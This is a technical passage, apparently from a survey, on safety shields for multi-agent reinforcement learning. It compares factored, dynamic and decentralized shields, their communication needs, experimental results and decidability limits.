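An agent that sometimes slips sideways causes a similar problem where three regions meet. Its move could end in either of two neighbouring regions, but the algorithm allows for only one. The designer would have to change the algorithm so that it sends a join request to every region the agent might enter or touch, and lets the agent move only if all of them accept.

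### Agents that cannot stop

The method needs a default action that is safe whenever a shield blocks a crossing. "Stay" works on a grid where agents can stop immediately, but not for agents with momentum. In the particle environment that Xiao and colleagues used, actions control acceleration, so an agent that chooses "stay" keeps moving at its current velocity. They added a "brake" action, but a faster agent still needs a longer distance to stop.

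Suppose an agent moved three cells in the last step and can slow down by one cell per step. It will cover another 2 + 1 = 3 cells before it stops. If it is already in a region three cells wide and heading for the far border, it can no longer stop before that border. Before entering the region, it would have needed permission to cross the far border. The regional game must therefore include speeds, and the shields must decide on a crossing while the agent still has room to brake.

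*Decentralized Control Synthesis for Air Traffic Management in Urban Air Mobility* (Bharadwaj, Carr and colleagues, 2021) presents one solution, with regional controllers for air taxis that fly set routes instead of learning. Neighbouring regions overlap. In the overlap, the next region's controller takes responsibility for the vehicle and can make it loiter until it can safely enter the region.

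Loitering replaces "stay" for vehicles that have to keep flying, but it uses energy and takes up airspace. A vehicle waiting in the overlap also reduces the number of others that the region behind it can accept. Each controller therefore guarantees to its neighbours that it will not keep a vehicle waiting for more than T steps. The designers chose these limits by hand, and for some choices there may be no controller that meets all its guarantees.

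### Full regions and crowds

A regional shield can handle only a fixed number of agents at once, because its joint action has one slot per agent and the designer sets the number of slots before synthesis. Any agent can use any slot, so the designer doesn't have to recompute the shield when different agents arrive.

An agent asking to join also needs a slot, because the shield must check the agent's request together with the actions of the agents inside. If a shield has two slots and two agents are already in its region, it cannot evaluate a third agent's request. The published algorithm does not specify what happens then. The natural solution is to refuse the request automatically, which is safe as long as the third agent can wait outside the region.

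However, agents can wait safely forever. If two neighbouring regions are full and each contains an agent that needs to enter the other, neither agent can move first. The agents don't collide, so the safety rule is satisfied, but they never reach their targets.

Bharadwaj and colleagues address this by also requiring each controller to grant requests within a fixed time. In their simulations, congestion still spread between closely linked regions, as vehicles in one region had to wait for the next to clear, and that region had to wait for the one after it. In a setting with many overlapping regions, doubling the number of controllers cut average loitering time by only about 3 percent.

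More slots would reduce the number of refusals, but they make the game larger. With five ordinary moves plus "join" and "leave", each slot has up to seven actions. In a region of 3 by 3 cells, each slot also has ten possible positions, including "outside". Each slot therefore multiplies the number of pairs of position and action by up to 70. The table compares these upper limits with the earlier figures for a single shield on an 8 by 10 map, which would need twelve such regions:

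| Agents or slots | One shield for the map | One regional shield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160,000 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 64 million | 343,000 |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | 24 million |

Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields rely on very few agents ever interacting, and otherwise do not scale significantly better. The objection is right about scaling, because if any number of agents may gather in one region, its shield needs a slot for each of them and the game grows exponentially again. For a small team, however, the regional games can still be much smaller than the joint one. In this example, a regional game with slots for all four agents is about a thousand times smaller. The designer can also keep the number of slots low and accept that agents will sometimes have to queue.

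Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid the growth in another way. Their regional controllers count vehicles instead of tracking each one's position, so the number of states depends on the number of landing sites in the region, not the size of the fleet. Synthesis took 23 seconds with three sites and almost four hours with five. Counts are enough because the controllers only limit how many vehicles are in a region. A shield that has to prevent two robots from entering the same cell needs their positions.

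Region size involves a similar trade-off, because larger regions mean fewer crossings but their shields are harder to compute. In a 3 by 3 region, eight of the nine cells lie on the edge, so an agent is almost always next to a border. In a 5 by 5 region, 16 of the 25 cells lie on the edge.

### Experiments with two agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested centralized and factored shields on four grid maps called ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. Two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Each agent lost 1 point for a valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and gained 100 for reaching its target. After 1,000 training episodes, the researchers evaluated the agents over ten episodes with a 5 percent exploration rate. They averaged the results over ten independent runs.

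The experiments compared two learning algorithms. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent. In CQ-learning, agents usually act independently but take each other into account in situations where they have detected conflicts.

The researchers also used these maps for their test of larger collision penalties. With independent Q-learning, higher penalties failed to rule out collisions and made the agents take many more steps; MIT and SUNY were the maps where they gave up on their targets. CQ-learning did better, and its collisions fell quickly even at fairly low penalties. But they did not disappear reliably, as the main comparison shows. Each entry gives reward / steps / collisions:

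| Map (fewest possible steps) | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ, centralized shield | CQ, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | −10.20 / 30.35 / 20.30 | 89.53 / 8.66 / 0.40 | 93.85 / 7.03 / 0 | 93.74 / 7.31 / 0 |
| Pentagon (10) | −19.17 / 46.58 / 11.60 | 88.96 / 10.96 / 0.20 | 88.44 / 12.08 / 0 | 84.88 / 13.20 / 0 |
| MIT (18) | 77.33 / 20.84 / 0 | 30.38 / 42.93 / 0.90 | 73.94 / 28.38 / 0 | 37.96 / 29.96 / 0 |
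| SUNY (10) | −160.18 / 34.80 / 72.60 | 84.78 / 13.97 / 0.30 | 88.44 / 11.97 / 0 | 83.77 / 14.02 / 0 |

Both kinds of shield prevented every collision. The agents still explored during evaluation, with or without shields, so some of the collisions without shields may have come from random moves rather than from what the agents had learned.

The centralized shield also improved the agents' performance on three of the four maps. On MIT, it raised CQ-learning's reward from 30.38 to 73.94 and cut the number of steps by more than 14. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. On Pentagon, the shielded agents were slightly slower and earned slightly less. MIT was also the only map where independent Q-learning did best, with no collisions and the highest reward even without a shield.

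Each factored shield covered a 3 by 3 block. The factored shields gave higher rewards than CQ-learning without a shield on ISR and MIT, and lower rewards on Pentagon and SUNY. They led to lower rewards and more steps than the centralized shield on all four maps. Rewards were lower by 0.11 on ISR, 3.56 on Pentagon and 4.67 on SUNY, but by almost 36 on MIT.

Waiting at borders cannot directly explain the gap on MIT, because agents with factored shields took only about 1.6 more steps. They may have hit walls more often, or the reported rewards may include the shields' penalties. The paper does not break the rewards down or show how much they varied between runs, so a few bad runs may also have had a large effect.

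ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that both designs guarantee safety without compromising the quality of the learned policies. The results support this for the centralized shield, with a small exception on Pentagon. The claim is too strong for factored shields, given the result on MIT. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that factored shields sometimes lead to worse policies, for example because agents lose time when they switch shields.

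### Experiments with four agents

Factored shields matter most for teams too large for a centralized shield. The researchers tested this on two navigation tasks, "cross" and "antipodal", each with four particles. They rounded positions to the nearest 0.1, and each shield covered a 5 by 5 block of the resulting grid cells. The particles earned more reward the closer they came to their targets and lost 1 point for each collision.

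They learned with MADDPG, an algorithm based on neural networks in which each agent also trains models of the other agents' policies. Over 20,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, the numbers of collisions were:

| Task | MADDPG alone | MADDPG with factored shields |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207.20 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419.20 | 0 |

Without shields, the agents collided about once per 97 episodes in the cross task and about seven times per ten episodes in the antipodal task. In the cross task, agents with and without shields earned similar rewards. In the antipodal task, the agents without shields earned more, even though they lost points for collisions. The 1-point penalty was evidently too small to outweigh the benefit of colliding.

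We cannot tell from the antipodal result how much of the lost reward was due to the regional design, because avoiding collisions may require detours under any shield. Comparing it with a centralized shield would have shown this, but computing one for four agents was infeasible. In the paper, only the experiments on two-agent maps separate the reward lost by dividing the shield from the reward lost by ensuring safety.

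Xiao and colleagues later tested factored shields with four agents on grid maps, again using CQ-learning. The factored shields prevented all collisions during training, but the agents took more steps and earned lower rewards than with shields that merge and split. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)*, a shorter report on this comparison by Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, found that agents with merging shields took close to the number of steps taken without any shield. Those agents avoided collisions too, so safety alone cannot account for the extra steps with factored shields.

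Xiao and colleagues could not use factored shields in their particle environment because it has no outer boundary and they could not compute shields for the entire space in advance. In an empty plane, a designer could in principle copy one regional shield as often as needed. This would not work where obstacles make the regions different or where agents move too fast to stop at a border.

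## Merging and splitting shields as agents meet

Regional shields delay agents at borders because neither shield has full information about the other's region. Xiao and colleagues developed dynamic shielding to remove this delay by attaching shields to agents instead of regions. Each agent starts with its own shield. When agents come close enough to collide, their shields merge into a joint shield, which splits again when they move apart.

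Within a group, the joint shield works like a centralized shield, so it can allow moves that regional shields block, such as a line of agents advancing together.

### The algorithm

At each step, the algorithm takes the joint state, the joint action that the agents propose and the current list of shields. It then does the following before any agent moves:

1. It sorts the agents into groups, for example by position.
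2. If a group has the same members as before and its shield has not expired, it keeps that shield.
3. Every other group gets a new shield, computed from its members' current states. A group also gets a new shield if one of its agents tries to leave the set of states that the old one covers.
4. The shields check their groups' actions in parallel and replace unsafe ones. Each agent whose action changes receives a penalty.

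Merging and splitting therefore both require building new shields, either for a larger group or for smaller ones. Xiao and colleagues leave the grouping distance to the designer. If agents move at most one cell per step and can stop at any time, two agents three or more moves apart can't collide in the next step, so they can keep separate shields. If a blue agent is close to an orange one and the orange one is close to a green one, all three need a common shield, even if blue and green are far apart.

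Each rebuild solves a safety game with a clock. A game state is a pair (g, t), where g is an ordinary game state and t runs from 1 to k. The team wins if it keeps the safety rule until the clock runs out. The solver only has to consider states the agents can reach within k steps. On an open grid, one agent can reach 2k² + 2k + 1 cells, which is 25 for k = 3. Two agents then have at most 625 joint positions and four have 390,625, compared with 6,400 and about 41 million on the full 8 by 10 map. The clock multiplies these numbers by at most k. The size of the game no longer depends on the size of the map, but it still grows exponentially with the number of agents if the whole team gathers in one place.

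In return, the solver has to run while the agents are acting. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how long this takes. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) discuss a single-agent shield that also does its analysis between decisions. Its computing time has no upper limit, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait without causing harm. The same caution applies here, and a moving robot may not be able to wait.

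The method also needs communication. The published algorithm groups agents using every agent's position and proposed action. A designer could use short-range radio instead, so that distant agents exchange nothing, but the members of a group must still send their states and proposed actions to the joint shield and receive its output within the same step.

### Experiments

On the grid maps with four agents, dynamic shields led to higher rewards and fewer steps than factored ones. Xiao and colleagues present these results in charts, averaged over five runs. Their text gives the number of maps as four in one place and six in another. The charts show the highest reward and the fewest steps the agents achieved during training, so they are good evidence that dynamic shields leave efficient routes open, but weaker evidence about delays in a typical episode.

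The researchers also tested larger teams of particles with momentum. They compared dynamic shields with a penalty for collisions and with control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that limit each action so that the system cannot leave a safe set. All three used the learning algorithm MADDPG. In the task where the particles spread out to reach targets, the results were:

| Agents | Penalty only: reward / collisions | Dynamic shields | Barrier functions |
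|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −84 / 1.3 | −77 / 0 | −75 / 0 |
| 8 | −119 / 10.0 | −112 / 0 | −118 / 0 |
| 12 | −141 / 38.2 | −129 / 0 | −138 / 0 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the advantage over barrier functions increases with team size. The averages are consistent with this, but even with twelve agents, the 9-point gap is no larger than the reported spread between runs. In a second task, which included adversaries, the gap with twelve agents was only 3 points.

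In these tests the shields used the true dynamics. In another experiment, the researchers removed the "brake" action and trained a small neural network on 300,000 practice runs to predict the particles' next positions. The safety rate, evidently the share of steps without a collision, stayed above 90 percent with up to eight agents, which still allows a collision in almost one step out of ten. Xiao and colleagues say the guarantee with a learned model holds "with high probability", but their analysis doesn't account for how prediction errors accumulate.

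### Does looking k steps ahead keep the team safe?

Xiao and colleagues state a theorem that the team is safe at every step, but Brorholt and colleagues object that shields with a k-step lookahead do not guarantee safety indefinitely.

The proof applies the argument for centralized shields to each shield from its construction to the next rebuild, at most k steps later. But it doesn't show that the next shield can take over from the state in which the old one stops. If the new game has no safe first action, the new shield has no action to permit. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that every rebuild starts in a state from which the agents can stay safe.

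If agents can stop immediately and standing still is always safe, every collision-free state meets this condition, even with k = 1. The theorem then holds on the grid maps if the grouping distance is large enough. Without such an assumption, the claim by Brorholt and colleagues holds.

Suppose blue can change its speed by at most one cell per step and has a top speed of four. It has just moved three cells, and there are nine empty cells between it and orange, which is parked at the end of a corridor and cannot get out of the way. Blue proposes to accelerate. With k = 3, the shield checks that move and two more steps:

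| Step | Cells blue moves | Empty cells left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accelerate) | 4 | 5 |
| 2 (brake) | 3 | 2 |
| 3 (brake) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (brake) | 1 | collision |

Since nothing goes wrong within three steps, the shield allows blue to accelerate. One step later, the collision is within range of a new three-step game, but blue can no longer prevent it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend that a shield have a fallback, such as braking, for states outside the winning region. That doesn't help here, because blue already brakes as hard as it can.

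The sets W₀, W₁, … from the centralized construction determine how large k must be. Wᵢ contains the states from which the team can stay safe for i more steps. If the designer replaces a k-step shield after m steps, it only ensures that the team is then in W₍ₖ₋ₘ₎. If this set equals the winning region W, the next shield is certain to have a safe action.

In the example, W₃ = W, because blue can stop within three moves even from top speed. So k must be at least m + 3, which is 4 if the shield is new at every step and 7 if each shield lasts four steps. If a shield runs until its clock expires, m equals k and its last decision accounts for only one step ahead, so no value of k is large enough for agents with momentum. This can happen in the published algorithm, because a group keeps its shield until the clock expires.

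Merging too late causes the same problem. Two agents moving towards each other at three cells per step need six empty cells between them to stop. If their shields merge when only five are left, the joint shield has no safe action, however large k is. The grouping distance must therefore include both stopping distances and the distance the agents can travel before their shields merge.

A designer who knows the longest possible stopping time can use it to choose k and the grouping distance. For more complicated dynamics, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey that the necessary planning time may be unknown. Alternatively, the old shield can allow only actions that lead to states the new one can handle, as *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* does for a single robot.

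### Other schemes that coordinate at run time

Several researchers had already addressed coordination between agents in 2019. Zhang and colleagues combined learned policies with a backup policy. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues let nearby agents replan their paths. In *Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems*, Dimitrova, Bharadwaj and colleagues built central shields that account for the cost of each correction.

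| Scheme | Computed in advance | Computed at run time | Who communicates | Deterministic environment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | automata for the rule and the environment | a k-step game at each rebuild | agents in a group with their joint shield | no, if the model covers every outcome |
| Zhang and colleagues | learned and backup policies | a simulation at every step | all agents with a central controller | yes |
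| Raju and colleagues | no shield | new paths when plans conflict | nearby agents with each other | yes |
| Dimitrova and colleagues | the whole shield | only the shield's corrections | all agents with a central shield | yes, according to Brorholt and colleagues |

#### Switching some agents to a backup policy

*MAMPS*, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also looks only a limited time ahead, but it requires the lookahead to end with every robot safely at rest. In their main example, the backup policy brakes as hard as possible and then stands still. A state is recoverable if this policy brings all robots to rest without a collision within a fixed number of steps. At each step, the controller works as follows:

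1. Assign every robot its learned policy.
2. Simulate one step, and then simulate the backup policy for all robots from the resulting state.
3. If every robot comes safely to rest, carry out the first step.
4. Otherwise, switch the robots that failed the test to the backup policy and return to step 2. If all of them were already using it, switch the whole team.

The repetition is necessary because one robot's braking can endanger another. In an example with three robots, the middle one has to brake to avoid an obstacle. The robot on the right would then hit the middle one, so it has to brake too, while the robot on the left can continue with its learned policy. A simpler method that treats the team as a single system would stop all three.

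If the team starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe forever, because the controller takes a step only if the next state is also recoverable, and switching every robot to the backup policy always provides such a step. In the braking example, this test would have stopped blue from accelerating, provided the simulation was long enough for blue to come to rest. A simulation that is too short makes the method more cautious but not less safe, because the controller treats any robot still moving at the end as unrecoverable.

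The method is less permissive than it could be, because it rejects states from which a robot could swerve to safety but not brake in time. It is also meant for policies already trained in simulation, so it does not address safety during training.

Brorholt and colleagues argue that the method does not scale because it is centralized. However, it requires fairly little computation. Each round either ends the search or switches at least one more robot, so n robots need at most n + 1 rounds, even though there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the policies. Collecting every robot's state at every step is probably the greater obstacle.

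#### Replanning among neighbours

In the method of Raju and colleagues, each agent carries an enforcer that can change only that agent's path. Agents within a set distance of each other form a communication group, which can extend through a chain of neighbours. Members of a group share their planned moves for the next ℓ steps. If two plans conflict, the agent with the lower priority searches for a new path around those with higher priority.

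For example, the blue agent plans to move three cells left and the green agent three cells down, and both would enter the same cell at step 2. Blue has the lower priority, so its enforcer changes the plan to left, up, left, left, down. Blue still reaches its target, in five moves instead of three. If an agent finds no way around, it may push others aside, but never the one with the highest priority. An agent that reaches its target drops in priority, so that every agent eventually has the highest priority.

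This approach limits delays as well as preventing collisions. Raju and colleagues prove that n agents deviate from their plans for at most n²ℓ steps before reaching their targets. With 50 agents and ℓ = 3, that is 7,500 steps, so the limit mainly guarantees that agents don't wait forever. In a test with 50 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, replanning took a few seconds per agent whenever a conflict arose. In a similar setting, they found a centralized shield intractable beyond four agents on a 5 by 5 grid.

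The proof assumes that agents can stay in place and that the map remains connected if any single link between cells is removed, which rules out one-lane corridors. Each group must also be able to enforce the safety rule on its own. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method relies on immediate communication. A reinforcement learning agent that picks one action at a time has no plan of ℓ moves to share. It would first have to predict its own future choices, including any random exploration.

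#### Choosing whom to correct

Dimitrova and colleagues address which agent a central shield should correct when several repairs are possible. Könighofer's slides on this work, *Shield Synthesis for AI* (2019), list two kinds of cost, one that counts the affected agents and one that differs between agents. With the second kind, a designer could make an empty delivery drone give way to a loaded one. A fair shield avoids correcting the same agent repeatedly. In the corridor where both agents try to advance, it would not always make the same one yield.

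The researchers demonstrated their shields on simulated warehouse drones. According to Brorholt and colleagues, the specification directly lists which actions are valid, so the shield overrides forbidden actions without accounting for how the system moves. It would not detect that a drone must start braking now to avoid a collision three steps later. For agents with momentum, a designer would first have to solve a safety game and could then use the costs to choose among the replacement actions that keep the team in W.

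## Finding out what the agents would have to tell each other

Centralized, factored and merging shields all rely on messages that arrive within a single step. Before building a network that fast, a designer can check whether the safety rule requires one. Melcer and colleagues identify two separate reasons why a centralized shield needs messages, and a designer can test each state of a finished shield for both.

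### Choices that depend on each other

One agent's safe actions may depend on what another agent chooses in the same step. Melcer and colleagues give the example of requiring an even number of agents to pick a certain action. Suppose three agents can each push or wait, so that four of the eight joint actions are safe. If one agent changes its choice in a safe joint action, the number of pushes becomes odd, so no agent can choose freely unless another learns of the choice and adapts. Two agents could decide for themselves if the third was told whether exactly one of them was pushing. Without messages, all three must fix their actions in advance. If they had other actions besides pushing and waiting, they would only have to fix who pushes.

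A Cartesian shield avoids this problem, because every combination of individually allowed actions is safe. To test for this property, let C(g, l) be the set of joint actions that the shield allows in state g when the label is l, and let Cᵢ(g, l) be the set of actions that agent i takes in at least one of them. The shield is Cartesian if, for every g and l that can occur together,

|C(g, l)| = |C₁(g, l)| × … × |Cₙ(g, l)|.

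For the corridor with the blue agent to the left of the orange one, and ignoring the walls, the test gives:

| Distance d | Joint actions allowed | Combinations of individual actions | Cartesian here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | no |
| −2 | 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | no |
| −3 or less | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | yes |

The agents therefore have to coordinate only when they are one or two cells apart, and even then one message is enough. At d = −1, blue can announce its move and orange can pick one that is safe in combination with it, which keeps all six safe joint actions available. A larger team can do the same in a fixed order, with each agent picking an action that leaves the later agents a safe way to complete the joint action. This allows every joint action that the centralized shield allows, but n agents need n − 1 successive announcements within a single step.

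### Actions that the others cannot see

The shield's next internal state may depend on actions that some agents cannot observe. Melcer and colleagues give an example in which each agent controls a valve. Every agent sees how much water flows through each valve, but not whether the other valves are open, and sometimes no water flows through an open valve. Suppose agent 1 may open its valve only if valve 2 has been closed for three seconds. The shield must then track how long valve 2 has been closed. If agent 1 sees no water flowing through valve 2, it cannot tell whether the valve is closed, so it cannot work out the shield's next state.

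In an unambiguous shield, every agent can always work out the next state from what it observes. The test compares pairs of joint actions that the shield allows for the same g and l. The shield fails if there is a pair for which

- the two joint actions lead to different shield states,
- some label can occur in both of those states, and
- at least one agent takes the same action in both joint actions.

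That agent may then see the same label in either case and not know which state the shield is in. The published algorithm has a stricter test, which requires the next label alone to determine the next state. Under either test, the designer should first merge duplicate states, because confusing two states with identical consequences does no harm.

A shield passes automatically if each label occurs in only one state, as in the cleaned-up grid shield. The particle shield's states also include the relative speed, so the same label can occur in more than one state, but the agents can still tell which state comes next if moves always have their intended effect.

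If a shield is not Cartesian, agents have to communicate before they act. If it is ambiguous, they can report their actions afterwards, as long as the reports arrive before the next decision. A shield that is Cartesian and unambiguous can run as separate copies, one per agent, without messages and without forbidding anything the centralized shield allowed.

### Observations that differ

Both tests assume that all agents see the same label. If they don't, the agents may need messages for a third reason, to share their observations.

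Suppose each of two agents sees only its own lamp, which is either red or green, and picks action 0 or 1. They must pick different actions if both lamps are red and the same action otherwise. A centralized shield that receives both observations always has a safe joint action, but the agents cannot guarantee that they follow the rule without messages. If agent 1 picks 0 when its lamp is green, agent 2 must always pick 0, because their actions must match whenever agent 1's lamp is green. Agent 1 must then also pick 0 when its lamp is red, because agent 2's lamp might be green. Both agents therefore pick 0 when both lamps are red, which breaks the rule. The same argument applies if agent 1 picks 1 when its lamp is green.

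One message solves the problem. If agent 1 reports the colour of its lamp and always picks 0, agent 2 can pick the right action. If the rule depended only on agent 1's lamp, no message would be needed, because agent 2 could always pick 0 and agent 1 could choose its action according to its lamp.

### Late and lost messages

The designs differ in how much they depend on the network:

| Design | What the agents send | When | Effect of a late or lost message |
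|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | proposed actions, and any observations the shield lacks; the shield sends back its decisions | every step, before anyone moves | the team may carry out a joint action that the shield did not approve |
| Factored | position and proposed action to the region's shield, and at a border also to the next region's | every step, before anyone moves | an agent at a border waits; inside a region, the effect is the same as for a centralized shield |
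| Merging | position, to find neighbours; state and proposed action to the group's shield | every step while agents are close | shields may merge too late; within a group, the effect is the same as for a centralized shield |
| Decentralized | nothing | never | none, but a missed observation can leave one agent's shield in the wrong state |

Staying put when no reply arrives is not always safe. Suppose the agents in the corridor are next to each other and the centralized shield approves (left, left). If blue misses the reply and stays, orange runs into it. To allow for lost replies, the designer can treat them like failed moves in the abstraction. At d = −1, that leaves the four joint actions in which blue moves left or stays and orange stays or moves right. These four form a Cartesian set, so the agents no longer need messages in this state. At d = −2, all eight joint actions remain safe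 if a reply is lost, but the agents still need messages to avoid both moving into the cell between them.

Tripakis and Amato (2024) note in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* that communication may be limited normally or because of a failure. A designer might therefore keep a decentralized shield in reserve for network failures, but the agents would have to switch to it in the same step. If only blue switches and decides to stay while orange carries out the approved (left, left), they collide as before.

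Delays also limit what agents can achieve. Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, studied two controllers whose messages arrive after at most k further events. He found an infinite hierarchy of control problems, in which some that are solvable with one limit on the delay become unsolvable with a longer one.

A decentralized shield can also depend on messages indirectly. If robots use each other's radio signals instead of their own sensors to determine how far apart they are, computing the label requires communication, and a lost signal can invalidate the guarantee.

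### One fixed joint action always works if everyone sees the same label

Agents that all see the same label never need to exchange messages. Melcer and colleagues point out a trivial solution, in which the designer picks one safe joint action in advance for every combination of shield state and label. A centralized shield guarantees that at least one exists. Each agent then carries out its own part and knows what the others have done, so there is no ambiguity about the shield's next state.

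Conversely, decentralized shields together form a centralized one, so if no centralized shield exists, no decentralized one does either. Melcer and colleagues warn that synthesizing a decentralized shield may be undecidable in some cases, meaning that no algorithm could solve the problem for every input. But with a shared label and a finite model, solving the ordinary safety game is enough to determine whether a decentralized shield exists.

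This makes the shield less permissive, because only one joint action remains for each state and label. On a grid, the designer could choose "everybody stays" in every state, and the agents would never reach their targets. A better choice of actions would be a fixed plan, which would leave the agents nothing to learn. A useful decentralized shield therefore needs larger Cartesian sets, such as the four joint actions at d = −1, and the decomposition algorithm searches for these.

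### Different observations and limited memory

When agents observe different things, a centralized shield may exist even though no decentralized one does, as the lamp example shows. How hard it is to determine whether a decentralized shield exists depends on how much the agents can remember.

If each agent's shield uses only the current observation, and there are finitely many observations and actions, a program can decide whether a safe shield exists by trying every possible one and checking whether the team can reach a violation in the finite model. It needs to try only shields that allow one action per observation, because a safe shield remains safe if the designer removes all but one of its actions for each observation. The search can still take a very large amount of computation. For two agents, each with five moves and nine possible observations, there are 5¹⁸ such candidates, or about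 3.8 trillion. If the shields can also use the previous observation, each agent has up to 90 cases to cover, and the number of candidates exceeds 10¹²⁵.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) say in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that decentralized synthesis is undecidable in general when agents observe different things. Their own shields use only the current observation or a fixed number of earlier ones, so an exhaustive search would determine whether such a shield exists. The problem becomes undecidable when memory has no fixed limit, because if a search with one remembered observation fails, more might be enough, and no general method can determine whether any number is.

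*Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) gives an example in which no fixed amount of memory is enough. Two monitors both see event b, but only the first sees a₁ and only the second sees a₂. After the run, they pool their records to find out whether the total number of a₁ and a₂ events was odd in every stretch between two b's. Each monitor has to remember whether its own count was odd or even for every stretch, however many there are. If they could exchange one bit at every b, they would not have to store this growing record.

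#### Why no algorithm can handle every case

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, in every case, whether two processes that receive different inputs and cannot communicate can be designed to satisfy a temporal-logic formula together. Tripakis proved a similar result for observers in *Undecidable Problems of Decentralized Observation and Control* (2001). An algorithm can determine whether one observer's record is enough to tell good behaviour from bad, but no algorithm can do this in every case for two observers.

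Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, give a proof that shows where the difficulty comes from. Their rule makes two agents print the run of a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, as a series of snapshots. At each step, the environment privately tells each agent either to print the next symbol or to pause. The rule requires the following:

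1. Both agents start with the correct first two snapshots.
2. When they have printed equally many symbols, their outputs are the same.
3. When one agent is exactly one snapshot ahead and its current snapshot correctly follows the other's, its next snapshot must correctly follow the other's next one.

A finite automaton can check this, because successive snapshots differ only near one position and the agents print them almost side by side. Neither agent knows when the other has paused, so each must always print output that would pass the check. By induction, both must print the machine's true run.

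If the rules also forbid every agent from ever printing a halting state, the agents can stay safe forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that the problem remains undecidable when each agent must have finite memory but no limit is set in advance.

For pure safety formulas, their proof uses a third process, which receives both agents' inputs and runs the automaton that checks the rule. A shield's specification is already an automaton, so two agents should be enough for the same argument. Chatterjee and colleagues show that memory never helps with simpler rules that concern only the current inputs and outputs, as in the lamp example, so the search for these rules is finite.

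In supervisory control, where local supervisors block events instead of choosing actions, the boundary between decidable and undecidable problems is slightly different. According to *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), an algorithm can decide whether supervisors can enforce a safety rule, but not whether they can do so while always keeping it possible for the system to finish its task. Thistle and Tripakis proved that the second problem is undecidable. The decidability result for safety does not automatically apply to shields, because supervisors may keep a system safe by stopping it, while a shield must always leave every agent an action.

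#### Which messages make the problem decidable

Agents don't have to share everything to avoid undecidability. Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, prove that distributed synthesis is decidable exactly when there is no information fork, meaning that no two processes each receive information that the other cannot deduce. It is therefore enough to rank the agents so that each knows everything the next one observes, which requires them to pass observations only up the ranking. However, Chatterjee and colleagues note that computing time can grow as a tower of exponentials.

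*Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) deals with agents that send each other their complete histories over links that change from step to step. For two agents, the synthesis problem is decidable exactly when at least one of the two messages is certain to arrive at every step, though it need not be the same one each time.

A designer can also work out which events supervisors need to share. The method in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* adds events to what each supervisor observes until the rule splits into one part per supervisor. Sharing every event always works. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard, but an existing algorithm finds a reasonably small set in polynomial time.

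## Splitting a joint shield among agents that see the same information

Agents that all see the same label can stay safe without messages by following joint actions fixed in advance, but this leaves them nothing to learn. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues published an algorithm that splits an existing centralized shield into one shield per agent. It starts with a fixed joint action and gives each agent as many other choices as it safely can.

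### The algorithm

The algorithm handles each pair of shield state g and label l separately. C(g, l) is again the set of joint actions that the centralized shield allows there. For each agent i, the algorithm builds a set Dᵢ of allowed actions. It also builds a lookup table R, which maps each label that may come next to one next shield state.

1. Pick any joint action in C(g, l). Each agent's set Dᵢ starts with that agent's part of the joint action, and R starts with the shield state that the joint action leads to.
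2. Go through the agents in some order, and try each agent's remaining actions in turn.
3. For each such action, list the joint actions it would make possible, by combining it with every action now in the other agents' sets.
4. Add the action if all these joint actions are in C(g, l) and R can still name a single next state for every label. Otherwise reject it.
5. After treating every pair of state and label, turn the sets and tables into one automaton per agent.

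The safety check in step 4 keeps the allowed set Cartesian, and the check on R keeps it unambiguous. In the paper's example, the starting joint action leads to state 2, where the agents see label L1. The algorithm later rejects an action that could lead to state 4, because L1 can also occur there and the agents could not tell the two states apart.

One pass through the agents is enough, because an action that fails the checks once would also fail them later. The other agents' sets only grow, and each added action creates more combinations that have to pass.

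An agent's automaton stores the last shield state and label. When the next label arrives, the automaton looks up the new shield state in R and allows the actions in Dᵢ for that state and label. The automaton's next state doesn't depend on which of these actions the agent takes. All agents see the same labels and use the same tables, so their automata always store the same shield state.

### Splitting the corridor shield

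Suppose blue is directly to the left of orange in the corridor, so d = −1, and ignore the walls. The centralized shield allows six joint actions: (left, left), (left, stay), (left, right), (stay, stay), (stay, right) and (right, right). Each label belongs to only one shield state here, so only the safety check matters. Starting from (stay, stay) and taking blue first, the algorithm does the following:

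| Action to add | New joint actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: left | (left, stay) | add |
| Blue: right | (right, stay), a collision | reject |
| Orange: left | (left, left); (stay, left), a collision | reject |
| Orange: right | (left, right); (stay, right) | add |

Blue may now move left or stay, and orange may stay or move right. These sets allow four of the six safe joint actions. The other two are (left, left) and (right, right), in which one agent moves into the cell the other is leaving.

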